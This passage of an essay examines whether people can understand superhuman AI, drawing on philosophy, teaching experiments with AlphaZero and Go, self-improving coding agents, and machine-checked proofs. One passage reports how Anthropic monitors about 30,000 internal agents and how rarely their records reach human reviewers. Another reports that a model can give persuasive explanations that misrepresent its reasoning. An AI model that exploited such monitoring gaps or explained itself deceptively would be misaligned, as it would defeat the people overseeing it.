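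Aaronson nevertheless doubts that future AIs will be to us as we are to dogs. In his blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, he compares that idea to expecting computers as far beyond Turing machines as Turing machines are beyond finite automata. He argues that computational power has a ceiling, and that after a singularity we could still understand history by playing it in "extreme slow motion". He later conjectured that a reasonably intelligent person could understand any physically possible AI perfectly well if it were slowed down by some factor, which he said might be something like 10²⁰. At that rate, one second of the AI's thinking would last about three trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe.

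The limit on computational power is well established, provided that physics allows no hypercomputers. But that limit is about which machines can simulate which others, and Aaronson's conjecture is about understanding, so it also depends on something like premise 3.

### Whether hard problems hold an AI back

The writer Ramez Naam used complexity theory to argue that AI will never get far ahead of people. He said that most important problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, so extra intelligence would bring smaller and smaller gains. For example, if the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team. The new mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

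The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such an AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort. He also points out that the theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but an approximate answer is often good enough. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. An AI could also use better-written code or more hardware.

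Small advantages can have large effects in a contest. Magnus Carlsen's chess rating peaked at 2882, and the program Komodo was rated about 3358 in 2016. Gwern calculates that Komodo has an expected score of 94% against Carlsen at his peak, so it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches if no games are drawn. He also notes that a human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat. Each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, but humans still came to control the planet.

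He quotes Aaronson's remark that robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us to defeat humanity, not quick solutions to every hard problem. These arguments show that complexity theory doesn't rule out a large advantage for AI, though they don't show that AI will achieve one. An AI could also far outperform people and still be understandable.

### Searle's room

Suppose someone did have unlimited time. Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese Room, is about what that person would understand. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the instructions and passes back other characters. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he doesn't know what any of the characters mean.

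Searle concluded that no computer understands anything simply by running a program. Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that includes the book and notes, and that this system may understand Chinese, just as a brain can understand something that none of its neurons does. Philosophers call this the systems reply. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and would still know no Chinese. Some defenders of the systems reply say that his brain would then support a second mind, which understands Chinese even though he doesn't.

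It makes no difference to premise 3 whether Searle or the systems reply is right, because on both views the man doesn't understand Chinese just by following the rules. Searle holds that nothing in the room understands Chinese, while defenders of the systems reply hold that the whole system does, or that a second mind does.

Šekrst and Skansi repeat the objection that Searle ignores efficiency. In Aaronson's account of this objection, Searle's story makes readers imagine something like the giant table of conversations. A compact, fast program that gave the same answers would presumably need to represent concepts and reason, so it would be a better candidate for a mind. Aaronson finds the objection interesting but declines to endorse it. If the objection is right, the program contains something to understand, but the man in the room might still never find it.

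Premise 3 says only that he *can* come to understand, and sometimes people do come to understand rules that they started out following blindly. Take these instructions. Write two numbers side by side. Halve the left one, dropping any remainder, and double the right one, until the left number is 1. Then add up the right-hand numbers that stand beside odd left-hand numbers. For 13 and 24:

| Left | Right | Include in the sum? |
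|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24 | yes |
| 6 | 48 | no |
| 3 | 96 | yes |
| 1 | 192 | yes |

The sum is 312, which is 13 × 24. A clerk could follow these instructions for years without noticing that they multiply. If he noticed, he might also work out why. Since 13 = 1 + 4 + 8, the method adds one 24, four 24s and eight 24s. The same reasoning works for every pair of whole numbers, and understanding it is quite different from having carried out the steps many times. Premise 3 requires that people could eventually find such an explanation for anything an AI does.

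### The trained dog

If being able to carry out the steps of a computation were enough for understanding it, the argument would apply to animals too. Critics in online discussions imagine an immortal dog trained to carry out the steps of a universal machine. With unlimited time and paper, the dog could run Mathematica, a program that does calculus, but hardly anyone would say the dog could therefore understand calculus. A chimpanzee with the same training could simulate a human brain. Nobody has trained an animal to do this, and no real animal would be reliable enough, but there would be few rules to learn, since Minsky's universal machine has only 28 instructions.

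The critics add that some people could learn to follow those instructions but could never learn linear algebra. Gwern makes a similar point with a parable about two worms, each with 302 neurons. One dismisses the idea of a much more intelligent "transworm", arguing that worms could compute anything a transworm could.

Defenders of the universality argument reply much as they do about ants. The dog does only the mechanical part, while its trainer chooses the program, prepares the input and interprets the result. People can learn to do all of this themselves. On this view, it is a mistake to compare the gap between AIs and humans to the gap between humans and dogs, because dogs never had the relevant kind of understanding.

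As with the ants, this answer makes the argument depend on both the ability to carry out the steps and a threshold of general reasoning, beyond which every mind can understand the same things. Some critics think it would be a strange coincidence if the highest possible threshold were the one that allowed our ancestors to start farming. A defender could answer that only a species past the threshold can discuss the question, and the first to cross it would probably start discussing it soon afterwards. That would explain why we are only just past a threshold, but not why there couldn't be another one above us. The threshold might also fall within the human range, as Hall suggested.

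### What notebooks and explanations add

Like Deutsch, defenders also point out that people can extend their memories with paper or computers. A reader who can keep only a few equations in mind can still check a proof of any length line by line, and probably no one could have proved Fermat's Last Theorem without writing.

Aaronson asks in a footnote why pencil and paper should count as part of a person's abilities if a computer does not. A principled reason is hard to find. But if computers count, "people can understand it" may come to mean that people can understand it with a machine doing most of the reasoning. In the extreme case, that machine might be the AI they are trying to understand. Even with paper alone, someone can check that every line of a proof follows from earlier lines without understanding why the theorem is true.

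People rarely understand something by going through every step, because a good explanation makes most of the steps unnecessary. Aaronson's example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. Anyone can see this immediately, but standard logic-solving programs of the time, given the same problem as a long formula, tried one arrangement after another. Researchers have proved that large classes of such methods need an exponential number of steps. An AI's 98 billion operations might also have an explanation that fits on a few pages.

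The difficulty is that some truths may have no short explanation. Mathematical proofs give a clear example. Suppose that, for some set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, a program could calculate a limit on how long the shortest proof of any theorem of n symbols could be. Another program could then determine whether a statement is provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Church's and Turing's results imply that no program can do this, so there is no computable limit. Some theorems of n symbols, for example, have no proof shorter than

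2^(2ⁿ) symbols.

New axioms may make some of these proofs much shorter, but the same reasoning applies to the new system.

A defender of Deutsch can reply that he only claims people can understand whatever can be explained. If a truth has no explanation that any mind could use, an AI cannot understand it either. That is a fair answer for truths that no mind can understand, but other truths could have explanations that only some minds can handle in practice. An explanation with a million connected parts might be too large for any person to survey but manageable for a mind with a much larger working memory. Someone with unlimited time might eventually master it, so this does not refute the in-principle claim. But the AI would still understand something that people with ordinary lifespans could not.

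### Who understands what is in the notebook

Egan claims that we could understand the aliens with the help of "a very large notebook", but some of his critics doubt that the understanding would be ours. One argued online that if a person spent billions of years working through a superintelligence's thoughts step by step, the understanding would belong to the person and notebook together, as in the systems reply. Gwern makes a similar argument about an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. He says the ant might understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be "in its notebooks rather than itself". He also asks how the ant would become able to use them.

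Another participant in the online discussion said that he could never have thought of the ideas in Egan's fiction, even with years to try. Someone replied that he could, if he simulated Egan's brain neuron by neuron or ran every possible program until one produced the same ideas. He accepted this, given a big enough notebook. The reply is technically correct, but it makes the claim much less interesting. Running every program would also produce every bad idea, and he would still have to recognise the good ones. If he simulated Egan's brain, the ideas would arguably still be Egan's.

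Aaronson's account of knowledge suggests a way to test whether the person understands. He proposes that knowing something often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591. Both tasks involve the same equation, but people know a fast method only for multiplying.

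Someone who has simulated an AI by hand can look up anything already in the notebook. But for an AI the size of Mistral Large 4, working out the first token of its answer to a new question takes another 15,500 years. By Aaronson's standard, this person does not know how the AI will answer. Someone with a good explanation of how the AI works might predict the gist of its answer in a few minutes without simulating it.

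## Experiments on whether people can learn what machines have found

Experiments can partly answer whether people can get a good explanation out of a machine. Most of the evidence comes from games, where programs play far better than any human and researchers can check a person's answer against the program's. All of it concerns incomprehensibility in practice, because no participant had unlimited time.

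### Rules that people can use but not find

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie suggested grading learning programs partly by what people learn from them. In his terms, a weak learner only improves its predictions as it receives more data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches its result to people, who then do better than they would by studying the data alone.

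Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) made this last standard measurable in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They define a program's comprehensibility to a particular group of people as the average accuracy with which those people can classify new examples after studying the program briefly and putting it away. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) repeats this definition. Inspection time, the average time people spend studying the program beforehand, is easier to measure. Yampolskiy quotes Muggleton and colleagues' suggestion that a long inspection time can stand in for incomprehension. That seems reasonable, although people may also give up quickly on a program they find hopeless.

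In one experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that participants could not work out a relational concept (one about how things are connected, such as "grandmother") from examples. But participants applied the concept correctly once they saw the definition that a program called Metagol had derived. Failing to discover an idea is therefore poor evidence of being unable to understand it, which helps defend premise 3 of the universality argument. Metagol's results are easier to understand than a neural network's, though, because Metagol states them as logical rules.

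### Explanations that do harm

Even explicit rules can leave people worse off. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) asked participants to play a disguised version of noughts and crosses, with the same winning patterns on an unfamiliar-looking board. Players took turns to occupy cells on a group of islands, and won by holding three cells on the same island or three with the same resource.

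A program learned how the first player, X, can win, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures. A "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. In terms of ordinary noughts and crosses, the rules were roughly these:

- to win in one move, complete a line;
- to win in two, make a move that leaves X with two pairs and O with none;
- to win in three, make a single pair that O has to block, so that the previous rule applies afterwards.

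Counting pairs is a shortcut. A player could reach the same decisions by working through every reply and every answer to it, but this takes much more effort.

Participants given short rules that were easy to carry out did significantly better than people who learned alone, while those given rules too complicated to learn or apply did significantly worse. Ai and colleagues call the useful range a "cognitive window". According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), an explanation does harm if learning it means searching through more possibilities than working memory can manage, and brings no benefit if following it is as hard as solving the problem without it. Teaching simpler concepts first can help, because the learner can reuse them and has less left to work out.

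Children master noughts and crosses, so the harm came from the explanations, not the difficulty of the game. When people fail to learn something, the cause may be how it was taught more than the limits of what they can understand.

Language models can now explain a program's choices in ordinary English, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says this makes it easier than ever to learn from superhuman systems. But *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found less encouraging results when it tested how well people learned a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to learn from. It compared people who learned alone with people who received either machine-generated explanations or short ones by an expert. Its subtitle states that explanations from language models "do not yet suffice" for teaching the strategy. The result may not hold for the more capable models released since. *The Past and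 Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a model can also give a persuasive explanation that misrepresents how it reached its conclusion, and proposes Michie's remedy of testing whether people can use what they have been told.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still recover many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

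AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations before it moves. At each position, the activity inside its network can be written as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for sets of weights on these numbers, most of them zero, that gave positions on the continuation AlphaZero preferred a higher score than positions on continuations it rejected. Each such set counted as a candidate concept. To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.

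The researchers then tested whether each candidate was teachable. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second test, for novelty, removed 27.1% of the rest. It kept only concepts that the researchers could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. Only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

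The teachability test removed the cases a sceptic would ask about, because grandmasters never saw an idea that an earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples. The test rejected 97.6% of the candidates, but this does not mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. Many of the candidates may have been familiar concepts, or patterns that fitted only one position. Others may have failed because every version of AlphaZero that could have served as the pupil already used them. The pupil was also a neural network of the same design as its teacher, so what it could learn is an uncertain guide to what a person can learn.

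Each grandmaster first tried a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

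Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better after this sacrifice if Black's pawn is on h6, but is lost if the pawn is still on h7. One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

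Yampolskiy's example of an ideal explanation for a queen sacrifice is showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves, but AlphaZero's line here ends only in a better position. Schut and colleagues also admit that it may not be clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster may have learned to find such moves without anyone being able to state the idea behind them.

The study had no control group who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the training may just have prompted the players to look for strange moves, although world champions already do that. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Their claims also became more cautious. In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment could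 not have shown this for the concepts they had filtered out. By 2025, they said the results suggested the concepts were "at the frontier of human understanding".

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides a far larger sample, because professionals have recorded their games for centuries. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and programs of similar strength became publicly available the next year. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game became famous because it looked so unlike human play. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose it.

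Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have made instead. If the chance was 52% after the player's move and 55% after KataGo's, the player's move lost three percentage points and scored 97 out of 100. Average scores were fairly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

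Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. Scores still rose among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. They also rose for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

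Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move that made each game different from every earlier recorded game. Before superhuman programs appeared, these new moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After the programs appeared, the gap was about 0.1, and players left known sequences earlier in the game.

Move quality was measured with KataGo throughout, so players who trained with similar programs may have gained some points just by learning to play like them. Shin and colleagues also could not prove that the programs caused the improvement. Better evidence that they did comes from South Korea, where men have to do military service. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compared professionals who could use the new programs with others who were in the army and had no access for at least six months.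 *Computers and chess masters* reports that the soldiers did not significantly improve, unlike the players with access. Military service itself does not seem to explain the difference, because it had no significant effect on move quality in 2015, before the programs existed.

However, Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games of Go played between 1600 and 2024 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in the choice of opening moves. His measures focus on the first two moves, so they would miss new ideas later in the game.

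Players have also learned part of the programs' style, entering complex positions that they handle less accurately than the programs do. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how much the fates of different groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another. The more they do, the harder it is for a player to deal with one part of the board at a time. This interdependence increased in professional games after AlphaGo, but the rise had begun after 2008, when programs were much weaker. In evenly balanced positions, human error rates still climb steadily through the late middlegame, while those of a mixed group of tournament programs seem to stay low.

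### Keeping a discovery after the machine has gone

Go players can consult a program whenever they like. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether people could preserve a machine's discovery without access to the machine. Their 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a network of links, each of which added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid losses, so the researchers expected them to miss this strategy.

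The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were machines that had practised on 1,000 networks. Each player in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before trying new networks. They did not know which players were machines.

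Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that began with machines, people learned it in the next generation, and in nine they kept it until the end. Between 30% and 50% of the people in later generations of these populations also described the strategy in writing, which shows that many had grasped the principle and were not just copying moves.

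Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task so that the strategy would be hard to find, easy to pass on and obviously successful. One sentence is enough to explain the strategy. They contrast this case with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold works at a superhuman level, but its discoveries have not yet given scientists new intuitions.

### Designs that work before anyone can explain them

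Engineers have met the same problem with hardware. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a program that imitated evolution to design a circuit for telling a high tone from a low one. The program tried random configurations on a real chip made of cells that software can reconnect, kept and recombined the best ones, and made small random changes. After several thousand rounds, it had a circuit that worked with fewer than 40 cells and no clock, the regular pulse that synchronizes most digital circuits.

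Some of the cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It also worked less well on a different part of the same chip. The evolved circuit apparently relied on physical effects that engineers normally try to exclude. In 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell published an analysis that explained much, but not all, of how the circuit worked. A Turing machine could do the same task, since a short program can tell the two tones apart by counting pulses.

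In late 2024, a group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University described wireless chips it had designed with AI. Engineers usually build the metal structures that carry high-frequency signals from a few well-understood shapes. Sengupta's group let a program fill a grid with metal in any pattern, and trained a neural network to predict quickly how each pattern would behave. The shapes look random, but the chips performed well when the group built and measured them. Sengupta said people cannot really understand the shapes.

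People can understand these patterns in one sense, because physicists have known the relevant equations since the nineteenth century and a standard simulator can calculate what any pattern does. But an engineer cannot say why a particular patch of metal is in a pattern, or what would happen if it moved, without running the simulator again. Someone who has simulated an AI by hand is in a similar position.

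### "Never" and "not yet"

A failed lesson shows only that those people did not learn that material from that teaching in the time they had. Keeping a list of machine discoveries that nobody understands is much like running Putnam's machine, which outputs "no" until a program halts. An item comes off the list when somebody explains it, as Thompson and Layzell largely did for the tone circuit after three years, but no amount of waiting can show that an item will never be explained.

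The successes are hard to generalise for a different reason. Schut and colleagues removed concepts that an earlier AlphaZero had not learned, and Brinkmann and colleagues chose a strategy that people could pass on. A more informative experiment would teach people a random sample of what a machine has learned, using the best known methods, and measure how the success rate changes with the time allowed. If the rate levelled off far below 100% after years of study, that would be good evidence of a practical limit, though a defender of premise 3 could still reply that the pupils needed longer.

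## Self-improving systems, machine proofs and opaque models in use

AlphaZero's program stayed the same while the grandmasters studied its moves. Some newer systems, all running on ordinary computers, rewrite their own code as they work, so they more closely match the AI in the universality argument.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may change itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, but in practice nobody can prove this about most changes to a real AI system. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead writes a new version of itself and tests it on programming tasks, without requiring a proof.

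The part that changes is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The first agent was deliberately simple. It had a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the company Anthropic), a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files. The system then repeats this loop:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of working agents. High scorers with few working offspring are the likeliest choices, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
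2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two so far tries another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

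After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in SWE-bench, so 50% is a poor guide to absolute ability. But the first and last agents faced the same problems, so the flaws probably don't account for the whole rise.

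Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so improvements in coding never fed back into the rewriting, and gains soon tapered off. The other had no archive and built each change on the latest working version, so one bad change held back everything after it. The full system did better than both. The ancestors of its best agent included two that scored worse than their parents, which a system that kept only improvements would have discarded.

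The system cannot change its language model, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, or the tests. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but they left that for future work because of the cost. They point out that the agents are written in Python, which is Turing-complete, so the system could build "any computable machine". Such a machine could still do only what a Turing machine can do.

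People can read the changes the system made. One agent learned to view a file by line numbers and replace a single passage instead of the whole file. Others made several attempts at a task and used a second call to a language model to pick the best one. The archive records each agent's ancestry, so a reader can trace each feature to the version that introduced it. Two weeks of self-modification did not make the agents' logic unreadable, but Zhang and colleagues warn that many rounds could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic".

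In this system at least, self-modification changes the readable code and not the language model, which is the part people find hardest to follow. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5% and the original agent 19.0%. The changes to the code therefore improved performance substantially, even with a model the agent had not evolved with.

### Its successors

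The Huxley–Gödel Machine picks parents differently. An agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants, so the system estimates an agent's promise from the results of its whole family. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a proof by the machine's designers that, under certain assumptions, knowing an agent's true promise would be enough to simulate Schmidhuber's original machine. A real system can only estimate this promise from a limited number of tests.

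Earlier self-improving systems mostly worked out each change from a single failure. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can also compare one agent's attempts at several tasks, or show an agent how a distantly related agent handled the same task.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% for the Huxley system and 78.3% for Liu and colleagues' system on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The systems used different language models, so the figures can't show how much of the gain came from better rewriting.

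Other systems can edit more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent as changing its own tools during a task. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can modify even its procedure for making modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

This last step still follows fixed rules, because an editable procedure is just more stored text, and the interpreter argument covers it. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes this point for the whole family of self-improving systems, provided that a Turing machine could also supply what the system draws on from outside, such as calls to a language model and test results. The paper also distinguishes showing that a rewrite improves a system's score from showing that the system can now decide questions that were previously beyond its kind of machine.

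### How much of AI research AI now does

AI companies are more interested in a larger loop, in which AI systems help build the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025, but that no AI system could yet design and develop its own successor unaided. Lines of code are a crude measure, since a research group can write far more code without learning more.

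In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research group Epoch AI designed and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area measured.

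Anthropic compiled these figures from its internal records, including staff messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky. The change is so large that the trend is probably real, but the 26% figure is imprecise.

The same release gives some idea of how little of this work people look at. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One automatic monitor checks their actions before they take effect. A second goes through the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand, for further automatic review. About 50 a week go to human reviewers. If those rates are right, the agents produce between 50 million and 100 million records a week, and at most about one in a million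 reaches a person by this route. Staff may well read others in the course of their work, but most of what these agents do is unknown to people simply because nobody has read it.

The newest figures come from METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but they depend on Anthropic's data. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal records and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

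There are reasons for caution besides the redactions. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's warnings that its index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold, as she writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

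A doubled pace leaves people less time to study each model before the next one replaces it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a remedy in an essay on 30 November 2026. According to a hostile account, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. He also wrote that AI still could not build its successor without people. His support for a waiting period suggests that he does not think studying such models is hopeless.

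### Proofs that people can check but not take in

Mathematicians have worked with computer results that nobody can fully survey since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken showed that if any maps needed five colours, the smallest of them would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand patterns. A computer then confirmed that a map containing any of these patterns could not be the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

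The strategy for proving the four colour theorem can be explained in a paragraph, but it involved too many cases for people to check reliably by hand. In the 1990s, another team reduced the number of cases to 633. In 2005, Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a version that the proof checker Coq accepted. This removed most of the remaining doubt about whether the theorem was true, but it didn't make the cases any easier to grasp.

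A later and far larger machine proof concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that satisfy a² + b² = c². In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour the longer list. Their program used symmetry and other shortcuts to reduce these to about a trillion cases, and the proof took up 200 terabytes.

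Nobody will ever read the whole proof, but people understand the question, the program that searched and the separate program that checked the result. They don't know why the limit is 7,825, and there may be no reason apart from the cases themselves.

### What a Lean check guarantees

A user of the proof checker Lean writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small core program then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step. In August 2026, OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten research results, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* notes that the proofs contained no "sorry".

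If the core program is sound and the proof has no gaps or unusual extra axioms, the formal theorem follows from Lean's axioms. But the theorem may not mean what its author says it means. For example, someone formalizing Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, might forget to require that the two numbers be prime. Lean would then accept a one-line proof. Lean's conventions can cause subtler mistakes. For instance, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because Lean's natural numbers do not go below zero. A person still has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

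A clerk with enough paper could carry out the core program's steps and still have no idea why the theorem is true. This is the gap in premise 3 of the universality argument, and mathematicians now encounter it in their work.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. Most were the work of a model it had not released or named. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

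The most famous claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which places certain zeros of a function on a single line. The manuscript claims to rule out zeros in a wide strip some way from that line. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," wrote Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, whom Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes. (The Fields Medal is one of the highest honours in mathematics.)

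Only about 300 of the results came with formal proofs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Three manuscripts were soon withdrawn, and the blogger thezvi says in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three came from the group without Lean proofs. Readers have to follow the arguments in that group's papers to find out whether they are right. OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that the correctness of such proofs is "hard to establish without expert review".

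Some experts could not follow the solutions. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Researchers quoted in the press also found explanations that made no sense. Others worried that they could not build on results without knowing how the model had reached them. Checking everything might take years, although the model spent only a few hours on each problem.

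These complaints are good evidence of incomprehensibility in practice, but it is hard to infer the cause from them. A paper can be unreadable because its ideas are too difficult, because it is badly written, or because it is wrong. The mathematician's remark about the bin sounds like a complaint about the writing, so it doesn't suggest that the ideas were beyond human understanding.

OpenAI's earlier releases suggest that the writing matters. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* reports that people helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs for the ten results of August. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says that its model's disproof in May of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points had already inspired further work. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but if mathematicians are extending the result,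 they must have understood a good part of it.

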